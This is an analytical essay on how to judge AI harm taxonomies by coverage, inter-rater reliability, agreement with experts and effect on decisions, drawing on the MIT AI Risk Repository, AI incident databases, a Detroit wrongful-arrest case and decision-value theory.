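# How to evaluate an AI harm taxonomy: coverage, reliability, expert agreement and effect on decisions

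## Harm taxonomies and how they are used

A harm taxonomy is a defined set of categories for sorting the harms, risks or incidents associated with artificial intelligence (AI). A typical one has categories such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and fraud, each with a short definition so that two people who read about the same event can put it in the same category. Some taxonomies sort risks, meaning harms that might happen. Others sort AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system played a part in actual harm or, on some definitions, in a near miss. Academics, regulators, AI companies and the people who maintain public incident records all use them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 74 documents that classify AI risks, all but five of which appeared after 2020.

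In information-systems research the word has an exact meaning. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2012), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, define a taxonomy T as a set of n dimensions, each with at least two characteristics:

T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

Each object in a taxonomy must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension, so the characteristics must be mutually exclusive and cover every object. AI harm taxonomies often do not meet these requirements. Slattery and colleagues observed that many let one risk fall under several categories, while others omit some risks to stay short.

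### Cause, harm and legal class

The taxonomies differ most in what they sort by. Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) sorts by technical cause. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for news reports, which seldom contain the technical findings that a mandatory aviation investigation would produce. An annotator first records the system's goal, such as face recognition, which is nearly always clear from the report. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, uses them and expert knowledge to infer which method the system probably used, and finally infers the likely technical failure. Each label is marked "known" or "potential" to show how confident the annotator is. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential", meaning they were experts' guesses. Because annotators consult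 earlier labels, a wrong guess could spread to later incidents.

Other taxonomies sort by the kind of harm. The AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the framework also separates harms that have occurred from harms that may occur, and has categories such as physical injury, financial loss and human-rights violations. A 2023 taxonomy of harms from algorithmic systems by Renee Shelby and colleagues has five broad kinds, including representational harm (demeaning or stereotyped portrayal) and allocative harm (the loss of a job, a loan or some other resource). The AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and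 controversies, has similar harm categories.

A law may classify AI systems by how much regulation they need. The European Union's AI Act bans systems in its "unacceptable" class and puts conditions on those in its "high-risk" class. The class depends on what a system is for, whether or not it has ever hurt anyone. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* applies these classes to recorded incidents, and places 3% in the "unacceptable" class and 35% in the "high-risk" class. No regulator has ruled on the Tracker's classifications.

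Sidhu and colleagues argue that this variety is not harmful in itself, since a taxonomy of causes and a taxonomy of harms classify different things and one database can use both. That seems right, but it is less reassuring when two taxonomies classify the same thing and have different category boundaries.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The largest attempt to bring the categories together is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues first released in 2024 and published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026. Their search found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these using software that learned from their choices and indicated when to stop. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43, and added another 31 that experts suggested. From these 74 documents they extracted every category and subcategory of risk, 1,725 in all. These are entries from other people's lists, so the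 same danger can be counted many times.

The team organised the entries by trying to code them with two existing taxonomies and changing the categories until they fitted. One result, the Causal Taxonomy, has three dimensions: entity (human, AI or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). Each risk gets one value in each dimension, which meets the strict definition of a taxonomy, but this relies heavily on "other", which is the entity for 21% of the coded risks. The source documents attributed 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, and placed 62% after deployment.

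The Domain Taxonomy sorts by hazard and harm, in seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains, in brief |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
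| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misaligned goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

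A risk may belong to more than one domain. The repository also doesn't estimate how likely or severe each risk is, so it doesn't indicate whether AI welfare or fraud, for example, deserves attention first. The numbering differs between versions. In the *Patterns* version, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the two are swapped on the project's web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* Merging datasets that use different versions by code number would therefore mix up these two categories.

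### Incident databases

Three public collections supply most of the cases to which people apply these categories. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Its founder built it with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and later through the database's own organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Editors group the reports about one event into a numbered incident. The database accepts alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment. According to its *List of taxonomies*, it currently hosts CSET's harm taxonomy, GMF and the MIT taxonomies, and each taxonomy's contributors are responsible for it. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database.

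The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically gathers and classifies news stories. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository takes submissions from the public and includes events that could have caused harm but did not. All three can include only events that become public.

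### One wrongful arrest under three taxonomies

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. They had relied on facial-recognition software that falsely matched him to someone who stole watches from a shop in 2018. The ACLU, the civil-liberties organisation that represented Williams, describes the case in *Williams v. City of Detroit* as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest of its kind. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 74* and labels it using three taxonomies. One of these is CSETv0, an early version of the CSET taxonomy, which covers the system and its setting.

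| Taxonomy | Labels on the record | What a reader learns | What the labels omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 | Specification and assurance failures; high autonomy; amateur end user; public sector | A public body used a system that departed from its designers' or operators' intentions and that people could not adequately monitor or control | The arrest; the part that police officers played |
| GMF | Goal: face recognition | The task of the system | The method, the technical failure and the harm |
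| MIT | Unequal performance across groups; entity AI; unintentional; post-deployment | The system worked less well for some groups, by accident, once in use | The investigation; the loss of liberty |

Some of these labels look doubtful even by their own definitions. "High" autonomy in CSETv0 means no human takes part in carrying out the system's action, but officers made this arrest, and the same page lists the software as decision support. An annotator supported the GMF label with a sentence about Williams taking a call from the police at work, which contains nothing about face recognition.

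The machine-assigned MIT label "entity: AI" matters more for anyone who wants to prevent the next case. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) quotes Detroit's then police chief, who testified that the detective had done "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The MIT scheme has a value for human causes and another that includes interactions between humans and AI, and either would fit at least as well. The label is defined by the cause as the source presents it, though, and many of the headlines blamed the software. A reader with only the label would have looked for the fix in the algorithm, but the 2024 settlement limited how Detroit police may use facial recognition, as the ACLU reported in *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*.

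No label in the table records the thirty hours in a cell either. CSET's later harm framework could record them, but although the page lists that framework as applied, it shows only the incident's number under it. The OECD monitor does better on this point with a different Detroit case. OECD's *Faulty AI Facial Recognition Leads to Wrongful Arrest in Detroit* (2025) cites emotional distress and a violation of rights as its reasons for counting the arrest of LaDonna Crutchfield, although the police dispute that AI was involved.

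Similar events can also end up in different categories. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 439*, the same police force arrested another Black man after a false match from the same supplier's system. Machine classification put that arrest under unfair discrimination but Williams's under unequal performance. The database lists a third wrongful arrest, from 2021, under lack of capability or robustness, which belongs to a different domain. A count of discrimination incidents would include the first two arrests and miss the third.

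### Counting, prompting and triggering

People use these categories in three ways. The most common is to describe and count incidents. The AI Incident Tracker, for example, put 426 incidents in the domain of malicious actors, and 329 of those under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. These counts are reliable only if the incidents were labelled consistently.

The second use is to help teams think of harms they would otherwise miss. Slattery and colleagues recommend that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist during design reviews. Overlapping categories are a minor problem here, because considering the same risk twice takes only a few extra minutes, but a missing category may lead a team to overlook a risk entirely.

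In the third use, a category triggers a duty or a safeguard. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, the kind of harm determines whether a company has two, ten or fifteen days to report a serious incident. Company safety frameworks can work in a similar way, with a safeguard that becomes mandatory once a model reaches a named category of danger. Boundaries matter a great deal in this use, because cases just inside and just outside a line are treated differently. Slattery and colleagues offer their repository to developers, auditors and regulators, but its domains overlap by design, so it works better as a checklist than as a basis for rules.

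How people use a published taxonomy can differ from what its designers intended. In *Exploring Purposes of Using Taxonomies*, Schoormann, Möller and Szopinski (2022) examined 227 sentences in which later articles cited ten taxonomy articles from information systems. In 100 of these sentences, the later articles made some use of the taxonomy or its subject. In another 33 they used only the method, and in the remaining 94 they did neither. The researchers identified nine purposes, including classifying objects, finding research gaps and building further taxonomies. Choosing between courses of action was not among them, though a sample of academic articles is poor evidence about that use.

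### How people build taxonomies, and how seldom they test them

Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and judged that nearly a third of the authors had relied on intuition. Their alternative has seven steps. The designer first picks a "meta-characteristic", the one broad property from which all the categories must follow, based on who will use the taxonomy and for what. The second step is to set the conditions for stopping. In the third, the designer chooses whether to start from real objects and group them by what they share, or to start from concepts and check them against real objects. The next three steps carry out that choice and produce a draft. In the seventh, the designer checks the draft against the stopping conditions and, if it fails, returns to the third step, where they may choose the other starting point.

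Some stopping conditions are objective, such as the last round adding no new categories and every category containing at least one object. Five are matters of judgement: the taxonomy should be concise, robust (able to tell objects apart), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. Nickerson and colleagues regard these five as necessary but not sufficient for a useful taxonomy. The only sufficient condition they could offer was that a taxonomy is useful if others use it, which they conceded is a tautology. Use is also hard to infer from citations, since many people in the citation study who cited a taxonomy did not appear to use it.

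Most taxonomy designers do not evaluate their taxonomies. For *Criteria as a Prelude for Guiding Taxonomy Evaluation* (2020), Szopinski, Schoormann and Kundisch gathered 446 information-systems articles and kept 356 after exclusions. Of these, 201 built a taxonomy and only 63 evaluated one. The 54 articles that reported their criteria used 43 different ones. Usefulness was the most common, appearing in 34 articles, but half of those did not say for whom or for what the taxonomy should be useful. Four articles used reliability as a criterion, and two used construct validity, which is whether categories capture what they are meant to capture.

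Szopinski and colleagues also proposed a better test for taxonomies meant to help with decisions. Researchers would give two groups of practitioners the same case, give only one group the taxonomy, and compare the quality of their decisions. The example Szopinski and colleagues cite for evaluating usefulness is a case study with no such comparison group. Evaluation is also incomplete in the AI field, where Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether independent users can reliably sort new risks into their categories.

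A prospective user can learn most of what matters about an AI harm taxonomy from four criteria. Coverage is the share of a stated set of harms that fits a substantive category, rather than "other" or none. Inter-rater reliability is how consistently people working independently assign the same case to the same category. Agreement with experts is how closely the categories users assign match those that relevant experts would assign. Effect on decisions is how the taxonomy changes the mitigations or rules people choose, and whether the change is an improvement.

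## What it means for a taxonomy to change a decision

Effect on decisions is the hardest of the four criteria to assess, because an organisation can cite a taxonomy, train its staff to use it and label every incident with it, yet make the same decisions as before. An evaluation therefore needs to distinguish four effects. *Adoption* means that an organisation cites, copies or formally uses a taxonomy. A *changed judgment* means that someone who uses it comes to a different view of a case. A *changed decision* means that they choose a different mitigation or rule, and a *better outcome* means that the different choice leads to less harm.

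Suppose a police force adopts a taxonomy by starting to label its facial-recognition errors by cause. If commanders who had blamed the software now blame careless detective work, their judgment has changed. If they then require independent evidence before any arrest, and would not have done so without the taxonomy, it has changed a decision. The outcome is better if the force arrests fewer innocent people and the rule does no greater harm elsewhere.

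On every rung of this ladder, a taxonomy has changed a decision only if the same people would have decided differently without it. If the force was about to tighten its rules anyway, the labels made no difference to that decision.

### Six levels from radiology

The ladder is adapted from a scheme for evaluating medical scans in Fryback and Thornbury's *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991). Like a taxonomy, a scan gives someone information but does not itself solve the problem. The scheme distinguishes six levels at which a scan might be useful, and each has a rough counterpart for harm taxonomies.

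| Level | What researchers measure for a scan | Counterpart for a harm taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Whether the images are good enough | Whether people can apply the categories consistently |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | How often readers of the scan detect disease that is present and rule out disease that is absent | Whether labels match those of experts |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Whether the doctor's diagnosis changes | Changed judgment |
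| 4. Treatment | Whether the plan for the patient changes | Changed decision |
| 5. Patient outcome | Whether the patient does better | Better outcome |
| 6. Society | Whether the benefits justify the costs | Whether the harm averted justifies the cost of labelling |

This scheme has no separate level for adoption. It needs one when applied to AI taxonomies, because adoption is the easiest effect to observe and people can easily mistake it for the other effects.

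Fryback and Thornbury held that success at each lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success higher up. Plenty of medical evidence shows that it is not sufficient. The chapter *Rationale for Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* describes randomised trials of emergency endoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for the source of bleeding in the upper gut. The procedure gave doctors more diagnostic information, but rates of surgery, length of hospital stay and deaths did not change.

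Electronic monitoring of the baby's heart during labour got further up the ladder. It was very accurate, and hospitals adopted it widely. According to the same chapter, it may have led to more operative deliveries, so it probably changed decisions too. But two critical reviews found little rigorous evidence that routine monitoring made births safer, and a trial in high-risk pregnancies found that listening to the heartbeat at intervals worked just as well.

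A changed decision is only a stand-in for a better outcome. In *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) explain that using this stand-in to evaluate a diagnostic test depends on two assumptions: the test improves accuracy, so that doctors change their plans for correct reasons, and the changed plans help patients. For example, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for breast cancer finds additional tumours and leads some women to have more extensive surgery, but Staub and colleagues considered it uncertain whether the extra surgery improved those women's health.

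Even in medicine, evidence is scarcer at the higher levels. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the six levels to 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe. It found peer-reviewed papers on 66% of the products but evidence at level 3 or above for only 31%. Of the 421 papers in the update, 57% examined diagnostic accuracy and 24% examined anything at level 3 or above. These products have paying customers and a regulator that demands clinical evidence. Harm taxonomies mostly have neither, so a lack of evidence about their effect on outcomes is unsurprising and doesn't count for much against any particular taxonomy.

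### Whether each rung is necessary

The other half of Fryback and Thornbury's claim, that each lower level is necessary, is less secure for taxonomies. A taxonomy can change a decision without any organisation adopting it, though somebody has to see its categories. For example, an engineer may read a published list of harms and change a design because of it, even if the engineer's employer has never heard of the list.

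A taxonomy can affect a decision even when people classify a risk incorrectly. For example, a team working through a checklist might reach the heading "fraud", realise that its voice-cloning tool could fool a bank, and then record the risk under "privacy". The checklist still helped the team notice the risk, despite the wrong label. Where a category triggers a legal duty, it can also change what people do without changing their judgment. A compliance officer may report an incident within ten days because it fits the legal definition, while privately thinking it trivial.

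Medical tests can sometimes improve patients' outcomes without changing their treatment, though this is the exception. Staub and colleagues cite a trial in which scans for low back pain made doctors more confident of their diagnoses but didn't change their treatment plans. Other research reported slightly better outcomes among back-pain patients who had scans, and attributed them to reassurance. *The influence of medical testing on patients' health* describes a range of such effects, good and bad for patients, that health professionals recognised. A harm taxonomy might have similar effects. Someone harmed by an AI system may value seeing an official category for what happened, even if no policy changes. Labels may also help a team reach the same decision much faster.

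The ladder is therefore more useful as a list of effects to look for than as a sequence in which each effect requires the one before it. A researcher who finds no change in judgment should still check for changed decisions, especially where the categories have legal force. But most designers of harm taxonomies hope to reduce harm by helping people choose better safeguards. That requires changing decisions, and the value of a changed decision can be calculated.

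### Decision value

For this calculation a taxonomy T is a partition, meaning a division of all cases into categories C₁, …, Cₖ so that each case belongs to exactly one. (Where categories overlap, each combination of labels can count as a category.) Let u(a, x) be the benefit of taking act a in case x, for example the units of harm it averts. The decision value of the taxonomy is

V(T) = Σⱼ P(Cⱼ) · maxₐ E[u(a, x) | x ∈ Cⱼ] − maxₐ E[u(a, x)]

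The sum is the expected benefit when the decision-maker learns the category of each case and picks the best act for that category. The last term is the expected benefit of the best single act for all cases, which is the most that someone without labels could achieve. The difference is zero when one act is best in every category. The Stanford teaching notes *Value-of-Information* state more generally that information has no value if it will not change the decision.

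In a simple example, 60% of cases are malfunctions and 40% are misuse. There is one response for each cause, and it averts 10 units of harm when used on a matching case and none otherwise. Without labels, the best policy is to treat every case as a malfunction, which averts 0.6 × 10 = 6 units per case on average.

| Labels available | Harm averted per case | Decision value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – |
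| Cause, no errors | 10 | 4 |
| Cause, 20% of labels wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Cause, 40% of labels wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Type of victim, no errors | 6 | 0 |

(The errors are equally common among malfunctions and misuse.) At 40% error, the labels are still better than guesswork but have no decision value. A case labelled "misuse" is exactly as likely to be a malfunction as misuse, so the label gives no reason to depart from the default. If half the labels were wrong, someone who followed them would avert only 5 units per case and would do better to ignore them. The formula assumes that users know how unreliable the labels are and ignore them when they are too poor. Real users may not know this, so a taxonomy can make their decisions worse.

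For the victims row, suppose half the victims are children, and malfunctions cause 55% of the cases involving children and 65% of those involving adults. Annotators could record this real difference perfectly. But malfunction is the more likely cause in both groups, so the best response is the same, and splitting cases by victim does not improve the decision. A taxonomy can therefore be labelled consistently, as measured by statistics such as kappa, and reveal real differences between groups, yet still have a decision value of zero.

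An organisation that must decide whom to warn, or which schools to visit, might still find the split by victim essential. A taxonomy's decision value depends on which decision it is used for, so the claim that a taxonomy "is useful" is incomplete unless it names the decision.

Two changes make the example more realistic. First, people without a taxonomy usually know something about the cause. If responders already identify it correctly in 80% of cases, they avert 8 units without help, and perfect labels add 2 units instead of 4. An evaluation that compares a taxonomy with no information will therefore overstate its value. Second, knowing the kind of harm matters less when one response works well against all of them. Suppose a third response, such as switching the system off, averts 7 units whatever the cause. The best policy without labels then averts 7 units, so perfect labels add only 3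 and labels with 20% error add only 1.

### Finer categories, cost and error

In an idealised setting, splitting a taxonomy's categories can never make decisions worse. This follows from a result in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), where the statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information, which he called experiments. One source is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using it can achieve any expected losses that are achievable with the other. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever the less informative source is a degraded copy, meaning that someone with the better source could reproduce it by merging or randomly scrambling what they have. He also proved the converse for problems with two possible states of the world. The online QuantEcon lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states the full equivalence and credits its completion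 to a 1953 paper by Blackwell.

The application to taxonomies is simple. Split "misuse" into "fraud" and "harassment", and anyone who has the finer labels can merge them again and act as before. If the finer labels are free and correct, their decision value is at least as high as that of the coarser ones:

V(T′) ≥ V(T) whenever every category of T′ lies inside a category of T

The two sides are equal if none of the splits changes the best response, as with the split by victim. Nobody could produce GMF's labels for causes by merging CSET's categories of harm, or the reverse, so the theorem implies that each taxonomy would be better for some decisions, even with perfect labelling. No single ranking of taxonomies can therefore be valid for every user.

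Labelling errors are a form of scrambling, which a QuantEcon lecture calls garbling. The lecture compares a signal that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time, the same accuracies as in the 20% and 40% rows above. When two states are equally likely beforehand, the better signal raises a person's belief in the state it indicates from 50% to 80%, while the worse one raises it only to 60%. Someone with the better signal could reproduce the worse one by reversing it at random a third of the time, but nobody could produce the better signal from the worse one.

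Error matters most when a more detailed taxonomy increases it. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Bins*, cites experiments in which people classified the same stimuli less accurately when they had more categories to distinguish. If extra subcategories raised the confusion between malfunction and misuse from 20% to 30%, the harm averted in the example would fall from 8 units to 7. Blackwell's result doesn't rule this out, because merging the new labels would not restore the old, more accurate ones. However, annotators who confuse one kind of fraud with another do no damage if both kinds call for the same response.

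Adding detail to a taxonomy has drawbacks even when every label is correct. Whitmeyer points out that people must learn, remember and consistently apply each additional category. Even a category they seldom use needs a definition. In the example, labels with 20% error are worth having only if they cost less than 2 units per case. Detail can also make it harder to learn from past cases what works. *Optimal categorization* (Mohlin, 2014) analyses a person who predicts something about a new object from the average of earlier objects in its category. The best category size is a compromise, because broad categories group different things together and narrow ones contain too few examples for a reliable average. The AI Incident Tracker's 329 incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation are a reasonably large sample for one category, but dividing them into thirty categories would leave an average of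 about eleven incidents in each.

Even if the number of categories is fixed, where their boundaries lie still matters. Whitmeyer studies how best to use a fixed number of categories when the evidence about each case supports only a probability for each possible cause. An arrangement is "maximal" if no other arrangement with no more categories is at least as good for every decision and better for some. Under a technical assumption about how the probabilities vary, the maximal arrangements are those that use every available category and are hierarchical in a precise geometric sense, with broad divisions first and finer ones inside them. Their categories also have no gaps. If a category contains one case that is 60% likely to be misuse and another case that is 90% likely, it also contains a case that is 75% likely.

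Any other arrangement loses information needlessly, and redrawing its boundaries would improve it without adding a category. Once the arrangement is maximal, improving it for every decision requires adding a category. The MIT repository's domains and subdomains are broadly hierarchical, but they overlap and their designers did not derive them this way, so Whitmeyer's theorem does not show that their arrangement is maximal.

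### Confirmation, justification and delay

The criterion is easy to apply when someone changes course after receiving a label, but often a label only confirms a plan. For example, a response team decides to patch a system, an analyst then labels the incident "malfunction", and the team goes ahead. The taxonomy may still have value, because decision value is an average over all the labels that might have come back. With perfect labels, 60% confirm the default, and the whole gain of 4 units comes from the other 40%. An evaluator can test whether the labels mattered by asking the team what it would have done if the label had been "misuse". If it would have patched the system anyway, the labels had no value for this decision, however reassuring they were. But if greater confidence led the team to stop an expensive investigation sooner, that counts as a changed decision.

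A taxonomy may also serve only to justify a decision. For example, a company might decide to release a product, then look for a category that makes the remaining risk sound acceptable and cite it in the announcement. The taxonomy has zero decision value for the release, because the company had already decided. Outsiders can't easily tell this from real use, which is one reason citations are weak evidence that a taxonomy changed a decision.

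The justification may still affect somebody else. If the category persuades a hesitant board or regulator to approve the release, it has changed their decision, and the test should apply to them. The change may not be for the better. Blackwell's result covers a person who uses information for their own ends, and a regulator who sees only the labels a company chose to present is in a different position. Requiring managers to justify decisions in fixed categories can still do some good if they abandon plans they would have trouble defending. That effect occurs before anyone writes the justification, so a researcher who studied only approved plans would miss it.

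Delay creates a different difficulty. Someone who labels an incident in 2026 may help a regulator to write a better rule in 2031. Nothing in the definition excludes this. If a set of labels might inform several decisions d, its total value is

Σ_d q_d · V_d(T) − c

where q_d is the probability that the people making decision d will consult the labels, V_d is the decision value if they do, and c is the cost of labelling. (One could also discount later benefits.) In the running example, with 20% error and one chance in ten that anyone ever uses the labels, the expected gain falls from 2 units per case to 0.2. The calculation is rough, but it forces a defender of long-term benefits to name a future decision and estimate how likely it is.

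A harm taxonomy that doesn't help anyone choose among the available mitigations could still help to find out which new ones work. MRI scans for multiple sclerosis are a good precedent. When *Rationale for Assessment of Diagnostic Technology* appeared, MRI was unmatched at detecting the brain lesions that the disease causes, but there was no effective therapy, so knowing the extent of the lesions did not help doctors choose a treatment. The chapter still called the scans extremely important for prognosis and for evaluating new therapies as they were developed.

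A taxonomy's delayed benefits depend on its categories lasting long enough. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a taxonomy based on AI methods and designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories solves that problem, but new records can then no longer be compared with older ones.

### The case for taxonomies as infrastructure

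A defender of harm taxonomies could accept all of this and still object that studying individual decisions misses most of a taxonomy's value. On this view, a taxonomy is shared infrastructure, like a system of weights and measures. The kilogram is useful because strangers can trade, keep accounts and compare prices without first agreeing on units, and a study of any one purchase would show almost none of that benefit.

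The argument is strongest where people need to work together. A hospital, a software supplier and a regulator that use the same categories can exchange reports without translating them. Each might prefer different categories for its own purposes but give them up to share a common set. *Categorization and Coordination*, a paper in economic theory, shows formally that wanting to coordinate predictions with others can be a rational reason to use coarse categories. So a group may be right to use a taxonomy that looks too coarse for any one of its members.

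A taxonomy also makes incident records comparable, a benefit that can't be seen in a single case. Sidhu and colleagues argue that analysis across many incidents requires a common taxonomy and reporting system. Researchers have used public databases to study which harms recur and to compare the risks developers anticipate with the harms that occur. Researchers in epidemiology, aviation and cybersecurity also use past incidents to forecast future ones. Labeling an incident contributes to this work even when the label doesn't change any decision about that incident.

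Keeping several taxonomies side by side, as the AI Incident Database does, also has a mathematical advantage. *The optimality of coarse categories in decision-making and information storage* (2016) describes how each criterion for sorting things can divide the categories of the others. The number of possible cells is therefore the product of the numbers of categories, while the effort required is only the sum of the effort for each criterion. The MIT Causal Taxonomy has three dimensions with three values each, so annotators learn only nine values to sort cases into up to 27 cells. Adding the seven MIT domains, with exactly one domain per case, brings the total to sixteen values and up to 189 cells.

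Two taxonomies that are worthless separately can be valuable together. Suppose half of all incidents are malfunctions and half are misuse, and half of each group involve public systems and half internal ones. Response A averts 10 units of harm when a public system malfunctions or an internal one is misused, and none otherwise. Response B averts 10 units in the other two cases and none in these. Someone who knows only the cause or only the setting averts 5 units per incident on average, the same as someone who knows neither, while someone who knows both averts all 10. An evaluator who tested the two taxonomies separately would give each a value of zero and might discard both.

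The example is artificial, but the problem is general. In *Comparisons of Signals*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) worked out when one source of information is more valuable than another whatever the user's aims and whatever else they know. Their condition, which is stricter than Blackwell's, is that every result from the better source must either reveal the truth completely or refine the result from the worse one. Error-free subcategories of an existing taxonomy meet this condition, but noisy labels often will not, so which set of labels is more valuable can depend on what other labels the user has.

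These arguments show that a study of one decision can underestimate a taxonomy's value, perhaps badly, but not that a taxonomy can be valuable without affecting any decision. The kilogram is valuable because it makes millions of purchases slightly easier or fairer. If nobody ever bought or built anything differently because of it, and nobody saved any effort, it would be hard to explain what it was for. The same holds for comparable records. Their benefit is difficult to measure, but it is still the sum in the formula for delayed value, spread over many users and years.

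No taxonomy covers the whole AI Incident Database, so its records are not yet comparable in the way the argument requires. Sidhu and colleagues accept that collecting information about incidents does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk. One open problem they list is how to validate the quality, usefulness and intended impact of new definitions of an AI incident. These definitions determine which events are recorded, so doubts about them extend to any count based on the records.

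Another weakness of the argument from common vocabulary is that it supports whichever taxonomy is already popular. Any set of categories would let people exchange reports if enough of them used it, including a set that hid the differences that matter for prevention. The argument is a good reason to agree on a taxonomy, but a regulator can't use it to choose between two candidates. It may also be a reason for caution, since a poor standard becomes harder to replace as more records depend on it.

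The objection is right that evaluators should look at many decisions by many users, test taxonomies in combination, and count time saved as a benefit. One experiment that found no effect from one list would not settle whether taxonomies affect decisions. But those who defend a taxonomy as infrastructure should be able to point to some of the decisions it supports, such as a regulator's decision to investigate a type of system because comparable records showed the same failure in three countries. If nobody can find such cases after several years of use, the most likely explanation is that the taxonomy has supported few decisions.

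## How much harm the categories cover

A taxonomy can inform a decision about a harm only if one of its categories fits that harm. For a taxonomy T and a stated set of harms H, coverage is the fraction:

C(T, H) = (harms in H that fit a substantive category of T) / (all harms in H)

Most people who ask about coverage mean coverage of all the harms that AI could cause. Nobody has a list of all those harms, so published figures are based on a substitute, such as the incidents in a database or the risks that researchers have named.

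Measured coverage depends on which substitute for harm is used. A taxonomy whose only category is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation would cover one of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains, or 4%. By the April 2025 figures of Slattery and colleagues, it would cover 5% of the risks named in the literature. But *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) places 15% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database in that category.

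The share of incidents in a category also varies between sets of incidents. Rao and colleagues put about 22% of the database's incidents under malicious actors and misuse. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three databases into 9,001 incidents, two-thirds of them from the OECD monitor, and put 43% in the same category. Among the 1,901 incidents they could match to the filings of companies registered with the US securities regulator, the share was only 8%, partly because many scam reports name no company. If each incident had a single label, a taxonomy without a misuse category would cover 57% of the merged set and 92% of the matched set.

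Counting also treats every harm as equally severe. To account for severity, an evaluator can give each harm h a weight w(h) and divide the total weight of the covered harms by the total weight of all harms. If a taxonomy covers 99 harms of weight 1 and misses one of weight 900, its coverage is 99% by count and about 10% by weight.

### Full coverage that informs nobody

A taxonomy whose only category is "harm" has 100% coverage, but it has no value for decisions because every case gets the same label.

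A taxonomy can cover every incident and still distinguish poorly between them. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorted 133 recent incidents from the AI Incident Database into nine domains, and all of them fitted. But 81 went under "misuse", which includes deepfakes, disinformation and the unapproved use of AI at work, and 36 went under "unreliable outputs". Two incidents picked at random would share a domain about 45% of the time, against 11% if the nine domains were equally common. The uneven counts may reflect how common misuse is, but someone who learns only that an incident was "misuse" doesn't know whether to guard against forged videos or careless employees. The taxonomy's 53 narrower sub-threats could separate such cases, but the paper gives counts only by domain.

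Coverage also reaches 100% when annotators must choose a category for every incident. *CORTEX* (2025), a scheme for scoring AI risks, assigns each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of 29 groups of vulnerabilities. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, uses a version of the MIT Causal Taxonomy without its much-used "other" values, which leaves eight causal types (2 × 2 × 2). An annotator using these types must blame either a human or an AI system, even for Robert Williams's arrest, in which both the police and the software failed.

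When every risk must be assigned to a category, a missing category can go unnoticed. Rao and colleagues classified the risks that developers mention under two taxonomies. DeepMind's had no category for a model's technical failures, so those risks were placed under "representation and toxicity", which made up more than 62% of the total. Under the MIT taxonomy, which has a category for technical failures, they made up 37%, and discrimination and toxicity made up 44%. An evaluator who counted unclassified risks would have missed the gap in DeepMind's taxonomy, because the affected risks were mislabelled rather than left unlabelled.

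A coverage figure is therefore more informative if coders could answer "none of these" and if it is reported with the number of cases in each category. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident categories can cover everything without overlapping and still be narrow enough to be informative.

### What researchers and governments mention

In the latest version of their review, Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework mentions 8 of the 24 MIT subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. They excluded documents about a single type of risk or sector, so specialised lists don't explain the low average. However, some of the included documents deal only with language models or generative AI.

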